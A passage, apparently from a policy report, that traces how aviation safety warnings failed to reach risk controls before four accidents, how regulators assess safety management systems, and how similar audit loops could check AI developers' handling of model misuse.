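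Finally, a description of how someone misused a model can teach others to do the same. Airlines can share a report about a steep arrival route without making the route more dangerous, but a jailbreak that leaks from the pool gives attackers a method they can use that day. The Frontier Model Forum already withholds some material from the public for this reason. It also plans to extend sharing to other frontier developers, and each new recipient could use the information to fix a model but could also leak it. Developers can reduce the danger by sending the working example first to the companies whose models it affects, and a general description to everyone else once those companies have fixed the flaw. This doesn't help with open models that people have already downloaded, because the developer can't fix every copy.

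## When did aviation's warning signals fail to reach risk controls?

Eight airlines can learn from a pooled database that a route is dangerous, but someone still has to change the route. Before each of the four accidents below, at least one organisation had evidence of the danger, but the relevant risk control stayed the same. In two cases, an organisation had had that evidence for more than a decade.

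For a warning signal to lead to a risk control, an organisation must collect it, analyse it to find the pattern or mechanism, judge how serious the risk is, decide what to do, and then make the change and check it. Failure at any one of these five steps can allow an accident, even if the organisation does the other four well.

### The DC-10 cargo door, 1972 to 1974

On 12 June 1972 an American Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door over Windsor, Ontario. The door opened outwards, so the air pressure inside the aircraft pushed against the latches. A baggage handler had forced the handle shut although the latches had not fully closed. When the door blew off, the air in the hold rushed out, and the pressure in the cabin above pushed part of the floor down onto the control cables. The crew managed to land in Detroit, and nobody died.

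The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, recommended two remedies in less than a month. The door handle should be physically impossible to close unless the locking pins were fully in place, and vents should let the pressure above and below the floor equalise. Dan Applegate, an engineer at the subcontractor Convair, wrote in an internal memo that he expected more doors to come open over the next twenty years, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Convair's managers did not pass his warning on to the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, partly because they feared having to pay for the changes.

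The FAA could have made the remedies compulsory by issuing an airworthiness directive. Instead, its administrator accepted an assurance from the head of the company's Douglas division that it would deal with the door through service bulletins, which were not legally binding. The company did not add vents to the floor. One bulletin called for a support plate to stop handlers from forcing the handle, but the factory's records wrongly showed that workers had fitted it to an aircraft that Turkish Airlines later received. On 3 March 1974 that aircraft lost its cargo door soon after leaving Paris, the floor collapsed onto the cables, and all 346 people on board died.

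The FAA and the manufacturer knew what had gone wrong at Windsor and how to prevent it, but they chose a weaker measure than a compulsory order. Nobody then checked the aircraft against its paperwork. The FAA made changes to the door compulsory only after Paris.

### The 737 MAX, October 2018 to March 2019

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS, flight-control software that can push the nose down without pilot input. The FAA issued an airworthiness directive on 7 November and completed a risk analysis on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal. The FAA estimated that the flaw could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it. Gizmodo gives the projected death toll as 2,920.9.

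The FAA let the aircraft keep flying with MCAS unchanged. Its directive advised pilots to review the procedure for an aircraft that pitches down on its own but, as Aerospace America points out, did not mention MCAS. FAA head Steve Dickson later told Congress that "immediate aggressive action was being taken". The FAA also said it had used the analysis to validate the directive, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the type three days later.

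The estimate of 15 crashes covers the whole life of a fleet that mostly did not exist yet, so it does not prove that the FAA knew what was coming. The FAA assumed 4,800 aircraft, with a life that Gizmodo puts at 30 to 45 years. In early 2019 airlines had fewer than 400. If the 15 crashes are spread evenly over all those aircraft and years, 400 aircraft would have between 0.03 and 0.04 crashes a year, or about a 1 to 1.5 per cent chance of another crash in the 132 days between the two accidents. An official who expected Boeing to repair the software within months could have found the wait tolerable at that level of risk.

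That number depends heavily on how pilots would respond. The FAA had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could comply with the directive and react successfully within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). At that rate, 15 crashes imply about 1,500 malfunctions over the fleet's lifetime. If ten crews in 100 failed, the same malfunctions would cause 150 crashes, and the chance of another crash within those 132 days would be roughly 10 to 14 per cent, a risk few officials would have accepted. The Lion Air crew had not had the directive, so their crash didn't refute the FAA's assumption, but the agency had little evidence to support it. A later Department of Transportation review found that the FAA "lacks quantifiable human factors data", including on how pilots react to abnormal situations, according to Airliner Watch (2023).

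Pilots may also have been poorly prepared. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly the MAX and the older 737 interchangeably. This gave Boeing a strong interest in keeping the extra training short. In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS much greater authority over the aircraft, but the FAA staff who assessed pilot training did not learn of this until after the Lion Air crash. The committee thinks they might have assessed the aircraft differently if they had known.

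According to HSToday, the FAA has since received recommendations to review the method's numerical safety guidelines and formalise training for the engineers who do the analyses and the managers who review them. These changes should help, provided that someone also measures how pilots react.

### Helicopter Route 4, 2013 to 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank that crossed the approach to runway 33. Helicopters there were limited to a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), shows that a helicopter at 200 feet above the eastern shoreline would pass about 75 feet below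 an aeroplane on the normal glide path, and closer still if it flew further out over the water.

There was no shortage of evidence, although much of it sat in separate systems. Some of the periods below extend past the collision.

| Source | Period | What it contained | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar data available to ASIAS | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 events in which an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically; in 85 of them, within 1,500 feet and 200 feet | ASIAS did not actively monitor these distances |
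| FAA flight-path data | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 encounters within 500 feet involving helicopters on Route 1 or 4 | Mostly studies of efficiency |
| FAA automated risk screening | June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 encounters flagged around the airport | FAA staff reviewed them and classed none as a near midair collision |
| Airliners' collision-warning systems | 2021 to 2024 | 5,328 traffic alerts and 78 instructions to manoeuvre, all because of helicopters | Airlines and ASIAS saw part of the data |
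| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters (not the same 85) | Airlines and ASIAS reviewed reports |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | None near the airport | None |

The airport's controllers had found the danger without most of this. After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, they formed a working group, which proposed moving Route 4 away from the runway 33 approach. Former members told the NTSB that they got little or no response. One remembered hearing that the route had to stay where it was for security or continuity of government, which might have been a good reason. The NTSB could not obtain any document recording the requests or a reply, so this account relies on the members' recollections.

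The group's second proposal is better documented. In 2022 it asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one where Route 4 met the runway 33 approach. The FAA accepted the group's changes to helicopter zone boundaries but refused the hotspots, because the term applied to movements on the ground and the chart's specification did not provide for hotspots. The FAA may well have read the specification correctly, but nobody seems to have asked what could be done about the hazard besides marking it on the chart.

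#### Why didn't the data prompt action?

The first of several reasons the NTSB found is that FAA staff largely looked for broken rules when they reviewed encounters that screening software had flagged by distance and closing speed. Controllers near the airport routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of other aircraft by sight, so two aircraft could pass very close without anyone breaking a rule.

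The most familiar indicator also missed risk at low altitude. An airliner's collision-warning system does not tell its crew to climb or descend when the aircraft is below about 900 feet, and this collision happened at about 278 feet. Below 900 feet the system still gives a milder traffic alert, but about half the airliners using the airport did not record those alerts in their flight data. ASIAS did identify some risk near two bridges further from the airport. But Washington's airport had 13.9 instructions to manoeuvre per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, so it would have looked unremarkable in a comparison of airports.

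People who could have changed their behaviour didn't know their aircraft were triggering collision warnings. The pilot of an aircraft without a collision-warning system may never learn that it set off a warning in another aircraft. One helicopter operator changed its procedures when it learned during the investigation that its aircraft had been triggering such warnings. Price (2026) told the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the FAA requires operators to share hazard information with outsiders, but that its guidance for its own air traffic organisation has no such requirement.

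The Army had the weakest information. Its pilots mostly believed that the 200-foot limit kept them clear of landing aircraft. Yet of 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 over thirteen months, 260 went above the limit at least once. The Army could not see this because it did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety, although Defense Department policy required it to. An Army official testified that the department had declined to fund the monitoring programme.

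PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, ran an SMS as the law required, took part in ASIAS and reviewed its pilots' reports, but it found no heightened risk because nobody gave it the data on distances. A company can do its part of the loop properly and still miss a hazard that only someone else can measure.

NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists first among the causes the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to review routes and data regularly or act on recommendations. It also lists the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the tower team's workload and the Army's failure to ensure that pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters could be. Better handling of the warnings would therefore have addressed only some of these causes, but it could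 have led the FAA to remove the route sooner. The FAA took that section of Route 4 off the charts on 14 March 2025, just over six weeks after the collision.

### The MD-11 engine mount, 2002 to 2025

UPS Flight 2976, an MD-11 freighter, lost its left engine during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025. It crashed beyond the runway and killed its three crew members and 12 people on the ground. The NTSB had not said what it thought caused the crash when it opened a two-day hearing on 19 May 2026, according to OPB's *NTSB hearing will probe cause of fiery UPS jet crash* (2026). The account below therefore covers how people handled earlier signals, without assuming that handling them differently would have prevented the crash.

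Investigators have focused on a spherical bearing in the mount that holds the engine's pylon to the wing. AVweb's *NTSB Issues Update on UPS MD-11 Investigation* reports that the bearing assembly had fractured and had significant fatigue cracking. The same part had failed four times before, on three other aircraft. Aviation Week reports that Boeing, which took over McDonnell Douglas in 1997, received the first report of these failures 23 years before the crash.

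Boeing wrote to operators about the fractures in 2008 and revised the letter in 2011 to add a redesigned bearing, according to testimony reported by Cargo Facts. It had reviewed the failures and decided that they would "not result in a safety of flight condition". Boeing therefore added a visual inspection to the maintenance operators did every 60 months, and recommended the new bearing without requiring it, according to The Air Current. Aerospace News adds that operators could still install the old design as a replacement. Inspectors were to check whether the bearing's outer ring sat flush with the parts around it, which should reveal a ring that has broken and moved, but perhaps not one that is still cracking.

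UPS did not act on the 2011 letter, according to the NTSB (*NTSB Says UPS Didn’t Act After 2011 Boeing Letter on Defect*, Claims Journal, 2026). Airlines have to sort many letters from manufacturers, and one that says a defect does not threaten flight safety will naturally get low priority. Boeing's judgement about the defect therefore affected both companies' decisions.

The judgement may also have contradicted an older one. Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a 1980 McDonnell Douglas bulletin for the DC-10, the MD-11's predecessor, called failures of the bearing's ring a "safety of flight condition". If he is right, somebody at Boeing either had a reason to lower the rating or did not know about it. The NTSB said in January that it was examining the correspondence between Boeing and the FAA, which may settle the question.

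### Which link broke?

The classification below is a judgement, and each accident has more than one candidate.

| Accident | Main break | Also weak |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1974 | Decision: the FAA accepted voluntary bulletins | Follow-through: nobody checked the aircraft against its records |
| Ethiopia, 2019 | Analysis: the FAA relied on an untested assumption about pilots | Collection: the FAA's training assessors had not heard about the redesign |
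| Washington, 2025 | Decision: the FAA did not act on the controllers' proposals | Analysis: nobody tracked distances. Collection: the Army had no reports |
| Louisville, 2025 (provisional) | Severity judgement: Boeing saw no threat to flight safety | Follow-through: the new bearing was optional and inspections were rare |

The MAX case could also be classed as a failure of decision, because the FAA chose not to ground the aircraft. But that choice would have been much easier to defend if the agency's assumption about pilots had been right. A braver official with the same analysis might have grounded the fleet anyway, but an agency should not have to depend on having such an official.

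Before the Washington collision, controllers had already identified the exact place where the danger lay, but officials resisted their case. The NTSB's response includes good proposals for better data. It wants the FAA to define a "close proximity encounter" objectively, publish a database of these encounters and promptly notify everyone involved in a near miss. Before the collision, such analysis would mainly have given the controllers a stronger case to put to the same officials. That might have worked, because a count of 15,214 close encounters is harder to ignore than the worries of a group of controllers.

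### Would more reports have helped?

More reports would not have helped with the DC-10, and would probably have helped little with the MAX. After Windsor, the authorities had a complete explanation and a remedy. After Lion Air, the FAA had a crash, a known mechanism and a forecast, but it needed an experiment, such as timing ordinary crews in a simulator with the full set of alarms. It would also have helped the FAA to learn about the 2016 redesign two years earlier than it did, but that information had to come from Boeing rather than from pilots.

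Whether Washington needed more hazard reports depends on the organisation. The Army did, since its pilots in the area had filed none in the year before the collision. The NTSB recommended that the Army ask pilots why. The FAA already had several sets of reports, which it was reviewing for other purposes, and another hundred would have been added to those. Sending the existing reports to the helicopter operators would have been easier and, judging by the operator that changed its procedures, more useful.

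More reporting might have made the most difference in the MD-11 case. AVweb's *NTSB*, a news article on the hearing, reports that the FAA grounded the MD-11 and two related types after the crash, and that further bearing problems then turned up on other aircraft. Boeing may therefore have based its judgement on too low a count of these problems. But a higher count helps only if someone reconsiders the judgement, and Boeing had kept the same view through four failures.

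Another obstacle to reporting was that some FAA air traffic staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems. One specialist would not talk to the NTSB until she had formally retired. Controllers at the Washington tower, however, said they were comfortable using the confidential system. They did report, so fear does not explain why Route 4 stayed in place.

### How many similar warnings led nowhere?

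Once we know that a helicopter hit an aeroplane on Route 4, every earlier report about the route looks like a clear warning. This is **hindsight bias**, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. The best protection is to count the warnings that looked the same at the time but were not followed by an accident.

Warnings of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near Washington were hard to pick out because they made up a small share of safety reports. From March 2013 to March 2024, controllers filed 172,518 mandatory reports related to Washington's airspace, and only 90 of them, about one in 1,900, contained information on such close calls. Among airline pilots' voluntary reports, the share was about one in 190. An analyst reading these files in 2024, before the midair collision of January 2025, would have found plenty of other hazards to worry about. The airline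 PSA, for example, was monitoring Reagan National Airport for aircraft straying onto runways.

By contrast, 26 of the controllers' own 520 voluntary reports, or one in 20, concerned these close calls. The comparison is rough because the periods and reporting rules differ, but it suggests that controllers thought this problem unusually important, which the total number of reports alone would not have shown.

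None of the 85 closest encounters in the ASIAS radar data, spread over 39 months, ended in a collision. By the rule used earlier for risk matrices, this shows only that the chance of a collision in each such encounter was probably below about 3.5 per cent. With 26 such encounters a year, a risk that high would still mean almost one collision a year. The airport's longer history without a collision suggests that the true risk was much lower, but these 85 cases alone could not have shown it.

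The MD-11's record was even shorter. If one in four bearing failures led to a crash, there would still be about a 32 per cent chance of seeing four failures without a crash. Experience alone could not have shown that the failures were harmless, though Boeing presumably also relied on engineering analysis.

The fair comparison for the MAX is with other aircraft types that kept flying under a directive while the manufacturer prepared a repair. There are probably many, because regulators routinely give airlines time to comply, and most of those aircraft did not crash. The FAA's decision to let the MAX keep flying was therefore ordinary, but it was unusual to make that decision five weeks after a crash that killed everyone on board, with more crashes forecast.

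It is therefore fairer to ask whether the proposed change was worth its cost, given what people knew then, than to ask why nobody foresaw the accident. Marking a hotspot on a chart costs almost nothing, so even a small chance of preventing a collision would have justified it. Moving Route 4 would have cost more and might have raised security problems, but a drawing of the route and the glide path was enough to show the narrow gap, even without incident reports. Changing the DC-10's lock was also easily worth the cost. Grounding the MAX was very expensive, and the case for it was arguable on the FAA's numbers, so the untested number mattered a great deal. Until the NTSB finishes its work, it is hard to say whether Boeing should have required the new bearing.

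### What should an organisation check?

These checks apply to any organisation that receives warnings about its own risk controls.

- **Refusals.** Record who turned down a proposed control, when and why. If the reason concerns the form of the proposal, such as the wrong symbol on a chart, somebody must still decide what to do about the hazard.
- **Temporary controls.** Before relying on people to cope until a repair is ready, test whether ordinary people can do it under realistic conditions. Recalculate the risk with ten times as many failures, and see whether the decision changes.
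- **Blind spots.** For each indicator, ask where it cannot register the hazard. A low count from such a place is missing data.
- **Judgements that a fault is harmless.** Write down how many more failures would reopen the question, and search for older assessments of the same fault before lowering its rating.
- **Optional remedies.** Find out how many users have adopted them. Inspect a sample directly, because records can be wrong.
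- **People who appear in the data.** Tell them promptly, including those who work for somebody else. They may be able to fix the problem the same week.
- **Repeated warnings from the front line.** If the same people raise the same hazard twice, send it to a manager who did not handle it the first time, and give them a written answer.

An organisation that can manage only one of these should probably start with the refusals. They are far fewer than the reports, and in each case someone has already identified a hazard and proposed a remedy.

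## How can a regulator tell whether the loop works?

An airline can write down who refused a proposed control, set a date to reconsider the refusal, and let the date pass. Its records will look good for quite a while, so someone from outside has to check more than the records. In aviation, that is usually an inspector from the national authority.

Inspectors have long checked whether an organisation complies with the rules. According to MITRE's *Evaluating Safety Management Effectiveness* (2021), such audits are necessary to make sure a safety management system (SMS) is complete, but a later evaluation must also check whether the system protects the organisation from unacceptable risk in practice. This is much harder than checking that a manual exists, because a risk control can work only partly, only for a time, or by luck.

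### What States must now do

Amendment 2 makes this evaluation compulsory. ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), a set of slides for a regional meeting in Cairo, compares the old text with the new. Until now, ICAO only recommended that States periodically review the safety performance of individual service providers. From 26 November 2026, Standard 3.4.1.3 requires each State to have mechanisms to periodically assess service providers' SMSs, as well as to monitor their safety performance. Assessing the SMS matters because an airline with a poor one can still have a good safety record in a given year.

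The Standard leaves the method to ICAO's manual and does not define "periodically", so a State that assesses each airline once a decade might claim to comply.

The next provision, 3.4.1.4, now requires each State to have a surveillance policy that specifies when a service provider may resolve certain safety issues internally, to the authority's satisfaction. This was previously a recommendation about enforcement policy. Letting an airline correct its own problems is reckless unless its SMS works, so the authority needs a reliable assessment of the SMS first.

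ICAO has drafted new questions on State safety programmes and SMSs for its audits of States, and planned to try them out in two audits during 2025.

### Four levels

The most widely shared method comes from the Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG), whose core members are 18 aviation authorities, including the FAA and EASA. In SM ICG's *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool* (2019), the inspector judges each part of an SMS as present, suitable, operating or effective. Australia's regulator, CASA, has adopted the tool as an official form, according to its *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool and Guidance*. Europe's version, EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* (2023), uses the same four levels.

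The most important item for the assurance loop is 2.1.2, which covers whether the organisation verifies that its risk controls work. The table applies it to the coastal airline, whose first control, a notice to crews, failed.

| Level | General meaning | For checks on risk controls | Evidence at the coastal airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | The organisation has documented the process | A process exists to assess whether controls are applied and effective | A chapter in the SMS manual |
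| Suitable | The process fits the organisation's size, complexity and risk | The organisation has set responsibilities, methods and deadlines, and included its contractors | A named owner for the notice and a review at the end of July |
| Operating | Staff use the process and it produces an output | Staff verify whether controls are applied and effective | The July count and the audit of thirty flights |
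| Effective | The process achieves the desired outcome and improves safety | The organisation assesses its controls and acts to make them effective | The August reassessment, the earlier descent and the October count |

An inspector visiting in July would have correctly rated this item "operating", and one visiting in November could have correctly rated it "effective".

An item can be operating or effective only if it is present, and it can be present only if the organisation has documented it. A small airline whose chief pilot checks every control but writes nothing down therefore gets no credit. SM ICG requires documentation because it makes results repeatable. This is reasonable, since the chief pilot may retire and a successor would have no record of how the checks were done.

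Before an authority certifies a new organisation, every process should be present and suitable. An inspector can check much of this at a desk. Once the organisation is running, the inspector visits and talks to people to look for evidence that they use the processes.

### Following one report through the airline

EASA suggests that an assessor might choose one risk and follow it through the whole system, though neither EASA nor SM ICG prescribes a fixed procedure for the visit. EASA also lists some good opening questions: What are your main risks? How do you know? How do you know that your measures against them are effective?

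At the coastal airline the inspector could begin with the reports that the airline has closed. She should choose them herself, at random, because a company asked for examples will naturally offer its best. Suppose that she picks ten out of several hundred, and that one is the first officer's report from May. She then does four things with it:

1. She traces the report to the hazard register and checks that the entry on late descents changed. A closed report with an unchanged entry may be fine, but somebody should be able to explain why.
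2. She reads what the airline did about the hazard and when, including who agreed to wait until the end of July before reviewing the notice.
3. She interviews people separately. The first officer can tell her whether anyone replied. The pilots can tell her why they lower the wheels early at this airport, or that they don't.
4. She checks the result against the flight data, without relying on the airline's own chart. A change in how the airline defines an unstable approach would show up here.

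SM ICG also tells inspectors to look for cases where the organisation changed a control after assessing it. This is probably the best single test of the loop, because an airline that has checked its controls for three years without changing any either has unusually good controls or isn't really checking them.

If all ten sampled reports are sound, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 26 per cent of all the closed reports are defective. With thirty sound reports, that limit falls to about 10 per cent. The sample also leaves out everything nobody reported, so she should pick a few unstable approaches from the flight data and check whether they are in the register.

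The ratings still depend on judgement. SM ICG admits they may be subjective and recommends training, teams of inspectors and comparisons between their results. It advises against turning the ratings into a score. If an authority insists on scoring, EASA wants a much higher score for "effective" than for the levels below it, and no pass mark. Both fear that organisations would start aiming for the score. EASA stresses that assessors must not treat the tool as a checklist, and its web page, *Management System Assessment Tool*, describes the document as not legally binding.

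### What if the process runs but doesn't work?

If a process is not operating, the inspector should issue a finding, a formal notice of a deficiency that the organisation has to correct. If the process is operating but not effective, SM ICG says that the inspector may write only an observation, which suggests an improvement.

There are decent reasons for this. Inspectors can issue a finding only when an organisation has broken a rule, and few rules require a process to be effective. An organisation that expects a penalty for an ineffective process will also be less willing to show the inspector disappointing results.

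In SM ICG's tool, acting on a control that doesn't work belongs to the "effective" level. An airline that measured its failed notice every month, filed the charts and did nothing would therefore still be "operating", and under SM ICG's guidance it would not receive a finding. Annex 19 has the same gap, which regulators might have closed in the inspection tool.

EASA partly does, because its assessors may issue a finding against an ineffective process if the organisation repeatedly and structurally ignores indicators of the problem, or takes no action to improve. That covers the airline with the charts, though perhaps only after several bad months. An American inspector is better placed, because Part 5 requires the airline to put an ineffective control back through risk management. She can cite the airline for failing to do that, though not for choosing a control that failed.

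EASA also lets an authority inspect an organisation less often if all its processes are operating and four of them are effective: hazard identification, risk assessment and mitigation, management of change, and compliance monitoring. The organisation must also have no findings of the most serious kind and must have corrected the others on time. Performance monitoring, the organisation's own check on its controls, is not among the four, so an airline could earn less frequent inspections while that process was operating but not effective. This seems a mistake, because with fewer inspections the authority relies more on that check.

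### Boeing's SMS on paper and in the factory

Boeing is a good test of the four levels, because outsiders examined its SMS at length. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress required an expert panel to review the company's safety management. The panel, which included NASA and FAA staff, worked from March 2023 to February 2024. FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* draws on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews at six sites.

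The panel found that Boeing's procedures reflected both ICAO's framework and the FAA's, and a review of the documents alone could have ended there. But many of the employees the panel talked to did not know what the SMS was for or how it worked. The table lists some of the findings and the level each one puts in doubt. The panel did not use the scale, so the right-hand column is a judgement.

| What the panel found | Level in doubt |
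|---|---|
| The documents were complex and constantly changing, and one manual's only revision note was "Major Rewrite" | Suitable |
| Employees distrusted the anonymity of the reporting system and preferred to tell their managers | Operating |
| The panel could not verify that concerns reported to managers were captured and resolved systematically | Operating |
| Boeing had concentrated on risk management, and had not fully implemented all the parts of an SMS, which include safety assurance | Operating |
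| Boeing counted how many employees had completed SMS training, but not whether they had become competent | Effective |
| Asked for metrics on its measures to ensure that the unit doing delegated certification work could make reasonable decisions, Boeing supplied none | Effective |

The third row shows the most serious problem for the loop. Most concerns went to managers, and those reports did not consistently enter the SMS. A manager may well have fixed the problem quickly, but if the report wasn't in the SMS, nobody could connect it to similar problems at another site or find out a year later whether the fix had lasted.

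The panel's evidence is limited because its assessment of safety culture was mainly qualitative and its members had no mandate to investigate particular accidents. Things the panel couldn't verify may still have happened. The panel also praised some of Boeing's work, including training that became more practical each year and a programme in which trained groups of employees explain the SMS to their colleagues.

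#### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug, which fills an exit opening that the airline doesn't use, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that the four bolts meant to stop the plug from moving were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug months earlier to allow a repair to nearby rivets. Nobody had made the record that Boeing's procedure for removing parts required, so no quality inspector knew there were bolts to check.

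In 2025 the NTSB concluded that Boeing had failed to give its workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow that procedure consistently. It also faulted the FAA because its surveillance and audit planning had not ensured that Boeing dealt with repeated, systemic problems with the procedure.

Sampling can fail when, as in this case, a record is missing. An inspector who checks a hundred removal records and finds them all in order learns nothing about a removal that nobody recorded. To catch it, she would have to start with the aircraft and ask how the repair team reached those rivets.

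The FAA could act without a rule on ineffective processes, since failing to follow a procedure is an ordinary compliance matter, but it had to notice that the same problem kept coming back. SM ICG tells inspectors to review repeat findings. This is easy with a list of past audits, but inspectors can easily neglect it when each audit has its own team and report.

Boeing's SMS was voluntary at the time because American law did not yet require manufacturers to have one. The law now does, but the expert panel doubted whether the FAA could oversee the requirement effectively. It recommended that the agency prepare its engineers and inspectors for the task and agree with industry on clear measures of success. In September 2024 the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, and said it was tracking each one to completion, according to the FAA's *Review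 Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). By the panel's own standard, the completed actions will still need to be checked to see whether they worked.

### Does an SMS reduce accidents?

When regulators inspect an SMS, they assume that an organisation with a good one is safer than an organisation without. There is less evidence for this than one might expect for a worldwide requirement.

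A 2012 systematic review by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found about 2,000 articles, but only a few dozen were directly relevant. The Bureau concluded that SMSs appear to reduce accidents and improve safety in high-risk industries, but that there were few good empirical evaluations. It could not tell which parts of an SMS matter most, although management commitment and safety communication did affect people's attitudes to safety.

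An earlier review, by Robson and colleagues in 2007, covered similar systems that employers use to prevent injuries at work. The results were mostly favourable, but the reviewers thought the evidence was too weak to recommend for or against such systems.

A later study is more discouraging. In 2017 Kaspers and colleagues compared safety outcomes at seven European airlines with how much SMS activity each one carried out. They found few associations, some of which contradicted each other. This is evidence against the idea that more SMS activity means more safety. It doesn't show that an SMS is useless, because seven airlines are a small sample and a count of audits or meetings is a poor measure of their quality.

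Better studies would be hard to do, for several reasons:

- Companies that adopt an SMS early may be richer or better managed, and would probably have been safer anyway.
- As with CAST's enhancements, no comparison group remains once the law requires an SMS from every airline.
- A working SMS encourages people to report, so the number of recorded incidents may rise as safety improves.
- Accidents are too rare. Suppose a fatal accident happens once in five million flights, and an SMS halves that rate. Fifty airlines, each making 200,000 flights a year, would have about ten fatal accidents in five years without an SMS and five with one. If the SMS did nothing at all, they would still have five or fewer about one time in fifteen.

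ICAO is more confident than this research warrants. In its impact assessment for Amendment 2, it states that extending SMSs to certified heliports and international drone operators will reduce significant incidents and accidents, but it cites no study.

The requirement is still worth keeping despite the lack of proof, because it costs little compared with an accident and the reasoning behind it is sound. But without that proof, an authority should be cautious about rating a whole SMS "effective". A claim about one control is much easier to test. The coastal airline can check whether the earlier descent reduced unstable approaches, but it could hardly show that its SMS prevented a crash.

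### Who checks an AI developer?

The inspector's method would need little change to work for misuse of AI systems. An auditor could pick cases at random from the developer's list of banned accounts, such as the man who robbed small firms' payrolls. She should not start from the published threat reports, because the developer chose those cases. She would then ask what changed in the risk register, interview the investigator and the person responsible for the register separately, and look for a safeguard that the developer changed because an earlier version had failed.

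An AI auditor would find it easier than an aviation inspector to test whether a fix works. She can repeat the thief's method on the current model, in a closed test, and see whether the classifier now stops it, whereas the inspector can't ask a crew to fly a dangerous approach to test a new procedure.

Current European and Californian rules on outside evaluation don't require a check of whether the loop works. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must, with some exceptions, have independent evaluators test their riskiest models. These tests are valuable for showing what a model can do, but they don't show whether the abuse team's findings reach the risk register. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards, but it doesn't require them to use any. On aviation's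 scale, such a description would show at most that a process is present.

Other outside checks differ in what they could find out. An audit, as in Illinois's SB 315, would test the loop only if the auditor may choose the cases and follow them into the company's internal records. If she only reads the developer's safety framework and confirms that the company has the documents it describes, she repeats the desk review that Boeing could have passed. A registry of auditors, such as California's, can help a developer or a government find someone qualified, but other rules determine what the auditor examines. The White House accord is an agreement, not a statute, so no inspector has the power to issue a finding under it. None of these guarantees that anyone will trace a misuse finding to a safeguard.

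Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, are the most promising way to check the loop. An evaluator who is there every week could see a misuse case come in, ask about it a month later, and notice if the same weakness came back. She could also learn of cases that nobody wrote down, which an annual auditor would probably miss.

Aviation's long experience with checkers inside a company is only partly reassuring. The FAA delegates part of its certification work to Boeing, where more than 1,000 "unit members" approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on the agency's behalf. The expert panel found that a reorganisation had given them more independence, but that Boeing could still retaliate against them, particularly through salaries and the ranking used to decide who is furloughed. Some said that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers' behaviour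 changed or they received new assignments they had not asked for. FAA staff also said that the agency's own managers had sometimes reached agreements with Boeing that overruled the unit members and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either.

An AI evaluator employed by an outside body would avoid the first problem if the developer does not pay her or decide whether her contract continues. The developer could still restrict what she sees, move her to less sensitive work, or settle a dispute with her superiors instead of with her. Her terms should therefore let her choose which misuse cases to follow and require anyone who overrules her to give a written reason.

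## What would such a loop look like inside an AI developer?

An evaluator needs records to trace a misuse case through a company. Airlines keep a fairly standard set, and an AI developer could keep a counterpart to each one.

| Aviation record | Counterpart at an AI developer | In the proposals below? |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence report | Case note that names the register entries it contradicts | No |
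| Triage note, investigation file | Note on why the team did or didn't look further | No |
| Hazard register | Risk register | Yes |
| Safety risk assessment | Threat model with an estimate of the harm | Yes |
| Action plan with an owner and a review date | Plan for changing a safeguard, with the same two items | In part |
| Indicator chart | Estimates of misuse and of how well the safeguards work | Yes |
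| Audit report | Results of testers' attempts to get past the safeguards | Yes |
| Change assessment and sign-off | The same, for a new model, product or classifier setting | In part |
| Reply to the reporter | Reply to the investigator who wrote the case note | No |
| Minutes of the management review | The same | In part |

None of these proposals covers the whole path from a finding to a tested safeguard, but two documents supply most of the parts. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk register and a system of indicators. Most of the team works at SaferAI, which also produced the models of cyber misuse discussed earlier. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the American standards institute, covers threat models, testing and monitoring. The "no" rows and the order in which a developer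 would use the records are this report's own, modelled on the coastal airline. The fraud case below and its numbers are invented.

### The register entry

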